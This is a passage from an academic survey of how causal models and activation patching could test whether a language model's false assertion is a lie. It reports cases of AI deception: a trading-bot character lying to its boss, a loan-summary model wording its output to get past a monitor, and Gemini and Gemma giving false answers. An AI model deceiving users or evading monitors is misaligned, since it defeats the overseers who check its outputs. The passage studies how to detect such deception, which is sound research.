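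The examples come from Google's Gemini models. In one MASK question, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as if writing a scene in a novel. After MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

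In the other example, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. The same invitation to stop role-playing usually failed, and it took strong evidence or forceful prompting to change the model's answer. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed what the model believed about its identity. The evidence is behavioural, so the model may instead have been following an instruction very persistently. They find this less likely, partly because the "pretend" prompt should then have had the same effect.

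The objection is serious for anyone who infers B from another context. If an investigator asks a network the next day whether its claim was true, the question may produce a different estimate from the one the network had when it made the claim. Patches have the same problem, because an activation copied from a factual question may not match any state the network could have been in while playing a secret agent.

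B's dependence on the conversation is a weaker objection to treating B as a single variable, because a causal model can include an equation for that dependence. To decide whether a particular assertion was a lie, we need the value of B at the time of that assertion, and researchers can return a network to exactly that point. If the prompt convinced Gemini that it was Qwen, then B had the value "true" for the claim "I am Qwen", and the assertion was a mistake rather than a lie, even if the same network would have rated the claim false in an empty conversation.

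Role-play creates a harder problem, because the network playing the agent may represent both that the facility is insecure within the story and that there is no facility. A causal model with a single variable for "the claim is true" can't capture both. It needs one variable for what is true in the story and another for what is true outside it. Either might affect the assertion, and researchers could try to patch them separately. If changing the network's estimate of the story's facts altered the agent's answer, but changing its estimate of whether the story was real did not, that would suggest that the network was acting out the scene.

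The objection would succeed fully only if different activations played the role of B in every context. Then no alignment map found in one conversation would work in the next, and Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement would not be met. The evidence so far is mixed. Truth directions differ between kinds of statement but appear to share a component, and Heidari and colleagues' direction carried over to new prompts with moderate success. Researchers can test this further by finding a candidate for B in plain factual questions and then patching it during role-play, in long tasks and under pressure to lie. If the patches stop having the predicted effect in some of these contexts, researchers would have to divide B into several variables or find another alignment map.

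## Experiments on intention variables

A network that asserts a claim it rates as false may be playing a part or following an instruction to give a wrong answer, rather than trying to deceive anyone. An accusation of deception therefore also depends on I, the aim that the listener believe the claim. There is less experimental evidence for such aims than for beliefs. Researchers have found and changed plans for routes, rhymes and answers inside networks, but none of these experiments isolates an aim to mislead someone.

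### Intended effects and side effects

Under the causal definitions of intention, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the outcome been certain whatever it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and his regret about the car reduces his utility by 1.

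| Bob's action | What is certain anyway | Payout | Garage | Car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights the fire | Nothing | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Does nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | The payout | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Does nothing | The car's destruction | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends the payout. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still do better to light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

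Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the condition formally. Let a be the agent's action, u its utility, and O a set of outcome variables. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if O belongs to some set O′ for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O′ fixed at the values that a would give it)],

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the inequality. E averages over everything the agent considers possible, and the maximum runs over a chosen range of alternative actions a′. The left side is what the agent expects from its action. The right side is what it could expect from the best alternative, if that alternative came with the same values for O′.

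The condition refers to sets because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If the risk of prison subtracts 20, planting the bomb is worth 80. If either victim were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50. Doing nothing becomes the better choice only if both deaths are certain, so Louis intends both. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's is worth nothing, Rufus's death satisfies the inequality by itself, and Sibella's is a side effect.

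An agent also intends the means to its goals. Bob intends to burn down the garage, even if he only wants the insurance money, because he would have no reason to light a match if the garage were going to burn down anyway and the insurer would then pay. This matters for deception because speakers seldom want to create a false belief for its own sake. A network that lies to make a sale intends the false belief as a means to the sale. But if it leaves out a qualification to keep its answer short, and foresees that this will mislead the listener, the false belief is an unintended side effect.

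Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable and must regard that value as the best of those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be out of the agent's control. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that gains when a user keeps watching, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep, but it can't make the user fall asleep. Ward and colleagues therefore fix the outcome only in certain circumstances, and require that set of circumstances to be as small as possible. This excludes users who would have kept watching whatever the algorithm did. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision was an actual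 cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model.

They also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Sahbane and colleagues prevented deception in the war game by removing such a path. They trained S in a version where its choice to defend or retreat had no influence on T, and S learned to be honest. In a second game, S could gain only by influencing T, so it learned nothing when that path was removed.

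An agent's intentions can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death. In that model the agent intends the hit but not the death, because the hit is what stops the trolley. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They think the smaller model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision. The right variables therefore depend on the distinctions the agent makes. In a network, researchers could check whether "the listener believes the claim" and "the listener buys the product" have separate activations, and whether they can patch one without changing the other.

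### Making the outcome certain through the prompt

These definitions refer to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which researchers cannot read directly from a network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this gives the same results as their main definition if the agent always chooses a policy that is best for it and switches to the alternative whenever it is at least as good.

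The test was tried on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which was told to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but still hinted when the question mentioned an apple instead. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

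The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognised what it was translating. Or it may already have known, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge, which makes it what Eronen calls a fat-handed intervention.

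### What an internal test adds

With access to the activations, researchers could try to change only the relevant state. One kind of test applies the definition directly by finding the activations that represent whether the outcome is certain, setting them to "yes", and checking whether the network abandons the action. In the banana game, researchers could patch in the state that normally follows the user saying the word, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the hints stop.

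In the other kind of test, researchers look for a state that represents an outcome before the network begins to act, overwrite it to represent a different outcome, and see whether the network takes different steps to reach the new one. The experiments below are of this kind.

It isn't enough for the output to change. A state that represents the word "rabbit" may make that word more likely wherever researchers insert it, without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore require two things of a plan in a language model:

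- *Forward planning*: the state causes the model to produce a specific word or concept, later than the next word.
- *Backward planning*: the state also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

Their example of a state that would fail is a representation of "Austin" that appears while a model reads "The capital of Texas". Removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would first write "is" even without that representation, so the representation probably plays no part in producing "is".

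Probes alone can't establish either kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) says that a place in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It calls the place a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the state there with one from a run aimed at another rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

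### Routes in games

The first clear cases came from games, because a change of goal should alter a whole series of moves. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could sometimes send the mouse to a different square by editing these channels to mark that square. The network also had other goals, which depended on the maze.

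In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes on the network's activations could predict, for each square of the board, how the player would later reach it and which way the player would push a box from it. When the researchers wrote a different route into those activations, they could make the network follow it. This is good evidence of a plan, since one edit made before the moves produced a new series of moves. But the goals in both games are places on a board, and neither game has a listener whose beliefs the network could try to change.

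### Planned rhymes

The best-known experiment on plans in a language model concerns a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the *features* involved, which are patterns of activation that a separate model picks out and that tend to represent a single concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal also disappeared, as expected if the model plans backward from the rhyme word.

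The intervention worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting the feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't examine.

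Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely. When the models had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely.

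The "accountant" features might have been raising the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the noun features while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate features that promote the right article. The plan is still modest, since it reaches only one word ahead. In a separate experiment, steering with the noun features often made the models produce the noun but rarely the article.

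Couplets gave a more negative result. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines to complete as couplets, and the largest model found a perfect rhyme for about 60 per cent of them. They then intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words before the rhyme also changed.

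To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line. The steering had therefore changed the line without making it better suited to the new ending, so the model showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

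Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of the larger models suggests why. A model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it retrieves the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. On this account, the features they changed encode what to rhyme with. Changing these features changes the rhyme, but the model doesn't use them until it has written most of the line.

Maar and colleagues also found evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models from one rhyme, such as "-ing", towards another, such as "-ight", using the average activations for 85 first lines with each rhyme. They changed only one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, whichever worked better. In all but the weakest models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the models normally managed to rhyme. For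 example, Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers also tested whether the earlier words in a model's line set up its rhyme. They removed the last word of a second line and asked the model to supply one without showing it the first line, so it had no sign that the word should rhyme. Every model still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The topic could also explain this result, because the first line influences the topic of the second, and a topic may favour certain final words. The same test on steered lines is more informative, since the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes.

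Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering towards a new rhyme word worked only immediately before the model had to produce the rhyme. When Jacopin inserted a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The intervention thus changed the next output but not the rhyme six words later.

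Those features came from a search for patterns that directly promote particular words, so the search might have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Jacopin's result conflicts less with the steering results than it first appears to. After the patch at the line break, the model could still attend to the original rhyming word in the poem. Maar and colleagues could steer at that word itself. If a small model retrieves the rhyme late, as Hanna and Ameisen describe, intervening should work at the rhyming word but not at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and may plan in a way that these models don't.

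### Choosing an answer before its letter

A multiple-choice question separates choosing an answer from naming it, because the model has to pick an option and then produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on school science questions with four options. Immediately after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters but left the texts in place, the probe still identified the chosen text at that point. The letter for that text became readable only shortly before the answer. They conclude that the models choose the content first and attach a letter to it later.

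Patching supports only part of this account. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that the probe reads with its value from a run that had a different answer. This had almost no effect on the model's answer when done immediately after the last option, but a very large effect when done at the final position before the answer. The early record of the winner was therefore easy to read but did not control the answer in this test. It may be a by-product of the decision or one of several copies.

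Another patch showed that earlier states do matter. At the end of each option, the models represent something like a score for whether that option is correct. When Wong and colleagues replaced a wrong option's score with a right one's, or vice versa, the logit for that option's letter moved towards its value in the run that supplied the new score. It moved 75 to 87 per cent of the way in the smaller model and 38 to 45 per cent in the larger. These scores look more like the basis of the decision than the readable "winner" does. An investigator who relied on the probe alone would have located the decision in the "winner" state, which barely affects the answer.

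The order of events could matter in a case of deception, because if a network settled on a false answer before it wrote an explanation, the explanation might be a means of defending that answer. Maar and colleagues point to work from 2023 in which Miles Turpin and others biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that rationalised them. Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt, which could have influenced the reasoning directly, without any internal state that represented the answer, even though the result looks like backward planning from a conclusion. To test for such planning, researchers would need to patch an internal state that may represent the chosen answer before the explanation begins, and see whether the model argues for the new answer.

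### From a plan to an intention

Even a clear plan might not be an intention. Language models learn to predict text, so a state that represents "rabbit" could be a forecast that the line will end that way. If the forecast had no effect on the model's choice of words, changing it would leave the rest of the line as it was. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku count against that, because the words before the ending changed too. They don't rule out a forecast that the model uses. But a model that is writing predicts its own words, and if it picks words that help a prediction come true, little distinguishes the prediction from a plan.

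To help distinguish planning from forecasting, researchers could also force an awkward word into the middle of the line while holding the "rabbit" state in place. A model working towards "rabbit" should choose later words that still lead to it, whereas one that is only forecasting should continue in whatever way suits the line so far. Researchers would also have to run the test without holding the state, to see whether the model keeps it. A planner can reasonably change its plan, so a single abandoned rhyme would be weak evidence against planning, but frequent recovery from many different obstacles would be hard to explain as forecasting.

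A forecast can also concern a writer or character with aims. To write convincing dialogue for a liar, a model has to track what the liar wants. Smith and colleagues discuss a common test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an illegal tip and may later have to account for its trade to its boss. If the model lies, researchers could find a state that represents the boss being misled, and that state could control every word of the reply. Even so, the state might represent Alpha's aim in a story that the model doesn't take to be real. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the author of a MASK prompt was likely to have, it very often named AI safety research or AI engineering.

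Behaviour that looks deceptive could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They raise the same question about a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect that this was a habit of wording rather than a plan to conceal anything. If the model represents the monitor, researchers could test this by changing that representation and seeing whether the wording changes.

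Sometimes the output itself suggests that the model did not aim to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user says that a correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A speaker who wants a listener to believe a false answer doesn't normally add that it is false. Smith and colleagues also consider that the model may have wanted to deceive but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimers. Under either explanation, a test based only on whether the model stated a known falsehood would count this as a lie.

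If a network has asserted something false in a scene that might be fictional, two interventions would distinguish the network's own aim from a reflex or a character's aim.

| Explanation | Network represents the listener as certain to believe the claim, whatever it says | Network represents the scene as real |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Assertion continues | Assertion continues |
| A character's aim | Assertion stops | Assertion stops |
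| The network's own aim | Assertion stops | Assertion continues |

The words "whatever it says" are essential because a deceiver still has a reason to keep lying if the listener believes the claim now but would give it up on hearing the truth. The definitions require the outcome to be certain under the alternative action as well.

Even when a lie is no longer necessary, a deceiver might keep telling it, because telling the truth is then at least as good for the deceiver but may be no better. Ward and colleagues' equivalence proof has to assume that the agent switches to the truth when the two options are equally good. If a network kept lying in such a case, researchers might wrongly conclude that it lied by reflex rather than to achieve an aim. They could reduce this risk by giving the network a small incentive to tell the truth. The prediction for a real scene is also uncertain, because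 a network that comes to see the scene as real might begin to take harm into account and drop an aim that it had.

Both tests also need activations that represent the listener's belief and the reality of the scene. The closest candidates are the records of what story characters know, which Prakash and colleagues found, and Heidari and colleagues' direction for test awareness. Nobody has shown that either plays the required role while a model is lying. Finding a candidate for I may be even harder. A planned rhyme appears as a particular word, and researchers can trace the causes of that word back through the network. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may never produce such a word. They suggest starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, but researchers would first have to match that action to a direction in the activations.

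## Testing independence, missing variables and stability

A causal model can be flawed even when researchers have found good candidates for both B, the network's estimate of whether a claim is true, and I, the aim that the listener believe it. The two candidates may be the same state, or the model may omit a component that would change the conclusion about what caused the assertion.

### Setting belief and intention separately

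If B and I are distinct, all four combinations of their values must be possible, as Franklin-Hall explains in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016). B may still cause I. In the toy model, I = max(B, G), so setting only B to 1 also makes I equal 1, which is not a flaw in the model. Researchers therefore have to set both variables in the same run to test whether each can be set independently of the other.

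The assertion A depends only on I, so it can't reveal whether B stayed where the researchers put it. They need a second outcome that depends on B. Let Q be the answer the network gives when someone asks it, in a copy of the same run, whether the claim is true, and assume for now that it answers sincerely. The model then predicts these results:

| B set to | I set to | Asserts the claim? | Answer Q | Description |
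|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | "false" | Silence about a claim it rates false |
| 0 | 1 | yes | "false" | Lie |
| 1 | 0 | no | "true" | Silence about a claim it rates true |
| 1 | 1 | yes | "true" | Sincere assertion |

The lie and the silence about a true claim are the informative rows, because B and I differ there. Suppose the researchers set B to 0 and I to 1, and the network asserts the claim but also answers "true". Then B did not stay at 0. Overwriting an activation fixes its value only at that place, and later layers can recompute B from the text. The researchers could overwrite B at those later places too. If the answer still follows I whatever they do, that counts against a model with two separate variables.

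No experiment can separate variables that are linked by meaning, such as saying "hello" and saying it loudly. Halpern and Hitchcock call an intervention to separate them meaningless. Researchers who find such a link should redefine the variables.

Researchers can often separate entangled activations, even though they can look similar. Suppose that two numbers, x and y, describe the relevant activations. The reading for the estimate, B, is x, and the reading for the aim, I, is 0.6x + 0.8y. Starting from (0, 0), adding 1 to x raises B to 1 and I to 0.6, which makes it seem that the estimate can't change without the aim. Moving to (1, −0.75) instead raises B to 1 but leaves I at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This would be impossible only if one reading were a multiple of the other.

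An alignment map that gives each variable its own coordinates, as the rotations in distributed alignment search do, lets researchers set any combination of values. Because this follows from how the map is built, it is not evidence about the network. The evidence comes from whether A and Q then match the table, though a mismatch may only mean that the network never produces that combination by itself.

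The test also relies on the readings it is supposed to check. If the network's aim were really y alone, the move to (1, −0.75) would have pushed the aim well below 0, but the faulty reading of it would have stayed at 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured a case in which two parts are easy to set separately but seem to carry one signal. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the attribute they asserted. Two neurons in three of the models, and one neuron in the fourth, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. When the researchers weakened both neurons slightly, later neurons responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each one alone. If the two influences had been independent, they would have added up exactly. Ahmad and colleagues conclude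 that when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

A model that treated these two neurons as separate beliefs would pass the four-combination test and still be misleading. However, two variables can be distinct even if their effects don't add up. If a fire needs both lightning and a match, for example, the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their effects alone.

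### A cause with a backup

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out a variable, as the smaller model of Suzy and Billy left out whose rock hit the bottle. The larger model adds SH for Suzy's rock hitting and BH for Billy's, with the equations SH = ST, BH = min(BT, 1 − SH) and BS = max(SH, BH).

Networks can have the same structure. Let P be 1 if a certain component writes the answer. Let D be 1 if a second component has the information it would need to write the answer, and let K be 1 if it does so. The second component acts only when the first does not:

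K = min(D, 1 − P) and O = max(P, K),

where O is 1 if the answer appears. P plays the part of Suzy's rock and K the part of Billy's. With P and D both at 1, the runs come out as follows.

| Run | P | K | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P ablated, K held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, uses ablation to test whether a component is necessary. P fails that test, even though it wrote the answer in this case. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies backups in language models as cases of what philosophers call *preemption*, in which one cause acts and so stops another from acting. It concludes that methods that ablate one component at a time probably miss many causes.

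### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Hitchcock use a definition of actual cause that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It specifies what an experimenter may hold fixed. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. The model's variables divide into a set Z, which contains X and the path from X to the outcome, and a set W with all the rest. For some other value x′ of X and some values w of W:
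   - setting X to x′ and W to w removes the outcome;
   - with X at x, the outcome remains when any part of W is set to w and any part of Z is set to its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The last condition keeps out irrelevant additions. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the forest fire.

Suzy's throw meets all three conditions when W contains only Billy's throw, set to 0. Billy's throw fails the second half of condition 2. If we set Suzy's throw to 0, we may still reset BH to its actual value of 0, and the bottle then survives even though Billy throws. For the same reasons, P = 1 is a cause of the answer in the network and D = 1 is not.

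This only works if SH and BH are separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a model with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. That variable can't represent both rocks hitting or neither hitting. In that model, no setting makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

Halpern revised the definition in 2015. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the revised version lets experimenters hold other variables only at the values they actually had. The last run in the table above holds K at its actual value, 0, and removes P, and the answer disappears.

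The two versions recommend different experiments when a second component does the same work at the same time as the first, rather than serving as a backup. An example is a fire that either lightning or a match would have started alone. If the match is held at its actual value of 1, the fire starts with or without the lightning, so the test doesn't reveal the lightning's effect. Under the revised definition, only the two together are a cause. Four runs can distinguish the possibilities. In the table, S is the second component, and each cell shows whether the answer still appears.

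| Situation | P ablated | P ablated, S held at its actual value | S ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is a backup for P | yes | no | yes | no |
| S duplicates P | yes | yes | yes | no |
| S does all the work | yes | yes | no | no |

The first column is the same throughout, so a researcher who only ablates P learns nothing about which situation obtains.

### Self-repair in language models

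McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, which moves information between positions in the text, another attention layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious cause of such backups.

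The most closely studied case is a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one was 2.57, and that ablating the three heads changed this difference by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Ablating these along with the first three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

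Gong and colleagues also ran the experiment the revised Halpern-Pearl definition requires. They ablated the three heads and froze the heads their method had picked out as backups at their outputs from the undamaged network. The logit difference then fell sharply. So the three heads were a cause of the answer "Mary", although they had seemed to hardly matter when only they were ablated.

Finding the backups is harder than freezing them. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement taken on it in the intact network. Someone who studies only the original run of an alleged lie could therefore miss the backup. Their method ablates each candidate with the original heads present and again with them removed, then looks for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect when the original heads are gone. It ranked a known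 backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network.

But the researcher must first choose which components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked the known backups above other heads only 40 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. If researchers start with the wrong candidate for I, they may find the backups of something else.

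Repair is seldom as exact as in the equations for P and K. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of various families and sizes, using ordinary text rather than one special task. The models usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the models overcorrected. Part of the repair came from a step near the end of the network that rescales the activations, rather than from another component replacing the ablated head's function.

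Some of the components that seem to step in were already active. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the three name-copying heads were removed. Two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise. These heads normally suppress a word the model is about to predict, so they suppressed it less when the prediction weakened.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation of self-repair. On their account, such a component is a *counterweight*, which always opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. In an example with invented numbers, the main component contributes 3 to the answer, the counterweight subtracts 0.7 times that, and everything else adds 1.5.

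| Run | Main component | Counterweight | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | −2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Main component ablated | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Main component ablated, counterweight frozen | 0 | −2.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Ablating the main component lowers the total by only 0.9, but with the counterweight frozen, the total drops by 3, the main component's full contribution. A backup would produce the same pattern. Researchers can distinguish a backup from a counterweight by gradually weakening the main component. A counterweight's opposition should shrink steadily from the start, while a backup that switches on when the signal fails should do nothing at first.

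In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly to the main neurons, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths of the signal predicted the response at other strengths, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights. This seriously challenges the idea of dormant backups, though it leaves three heads unexplained.

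On either account, the main component was a cause of the answer, so the dispute mainly affects what we should call the other components. The distinction would matter to an investigator who wanted to know whether a network had a second, unused way of producing a lie. A backup would count as one, but a counterweight would not, because it can only weaken or release a signal that comes from elsewhere.

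Suppose an investigator ablates a candidate for I and the network still produces the lie. The candidate may have played no part, or another component may have compensated. To find out which, the investigator can freeze other components at their original values and ablate the candidate again. But a real effect would stay hidden if the investigator froze a component that carries I's influence to the assertion, or left a compensating component free. The investigator therefore has to decide which components are on the path from I to the assertion, and that is a large part of the causal model being tested.

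### Adding and removing variables

The verdict on Billy changed when Halpern and Hitchcock added variables for the rocks hitting the bottle. To check whether a verdict is stable, they propose comparing a series of models, each of which adds a variable to the one before. If the answer to "did X cause Y?" keeps switching between yes and no, a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent who stopped at, for example, the seventh model. There is a strong reason to accept a model if the answer stays the same in all the models after it.

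They suggest that adding variables matters when it reveals a new path. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire would still leave two paths to the forest fire, one from the lightning and one from the match. In the story of the rocks, the small model has one path from each throw to the bottle. Adding SH and BH creates another path from Suzy's throw, because her hit also prevents Billy's.

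The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has proposed a rule for removing variables, which McDonald puts in terms of mediation. One can safely remove a full mediator, which carries the whole dependence between two others, but not a partial one. BH partially mediates between SH and BS. If we remove it by substituting its equation into the one for the bottle, we get

BS = max(SH, min(BT, 1 − SH)) = max(SH, BT).

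This still correctly predicts whether the bottle breaks for every combination of throws. But it treats Suzy and Billy alike, so Billy's throw counts as a cause again.

Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, states the rule more exactly. We can drop a variable from the middle of a model if it has one cause and at most one effect, and its cause doesn't also affect that effect directly. We can drop an exogenous variable by replacing it with its actual value. In both cases, every remaining equation must still be able to produce all the values of its variable. For example, we can leave oxygen out of a model of whether a match lights if the room has oxygen, but not if it has none, because the equation for the match could then never produce the value "lit".

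The rule has a surprising result in the toy model of a lie, where the equation for the aim is I = max(B, G) and G is the outside incentive.

| Case | B | G | Equation if we drop B | Equation if we drop G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 1 | I = G, allowed | I = 1, not allowed |
| Honest mistake | 1 | 0 | I = 1, not allowed | I = B, allowed |
| Mistake with a motive | 1 | 1 | I = 1, not allowed | I = 1, not allowed |

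In the case of the lie, we can leave the network's belief, B, out of the model if we only want to know what caused the assertion, because the incentive caused it and the network's low estimate of the claim did not contribute. But accusing the network of deception also implies that it did not believe the claim, and a model without B can't represent that. A model's causal verdicts can therefore be stable even when the model is unfit for deciding whether the network lied.

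Gallow also argues that the Halpern-Pearl definition is itself unstable, using a structure that could easily occur in a network. Suppose that an early component C sends the answer to P and also silences the backup K:

P = C, K = min(D, 1 − C), O = max(P, K).

C and D are both 1. If we hold K at its actual value of 0 and set C to 0, the answer disappears, so C is a cause. Now take it for granted that the backup is ready and drop D. The equation for K becomes K = 1 − C. K then has one cause, C, and one effect, O, and C affects O only through P and K, so Gallow's rule lets us drop K too. That leaves

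P = C and O = max(P, 1 − C).

Setting C to 0 now leaves O at 1, even if we hold P at 1. C is no longer a cause of O, although each step followed the rule.

Gallow changes the definition of a cause so that the verdict survives such removals. The finished theory, in *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow, 2021), treats a cause as something that passes on a departure from normal behaviour, so it needs a classification of states as normal or deviant. An experimenter can instead use path patching to send the changed value of C to P alone, while O keeps receiving the original C by the direct route. P becomes 0, 1 − C stays at 0, and the answer disappears. This gives the same result as freezing the backup, even in a model that has no variable for the backup.

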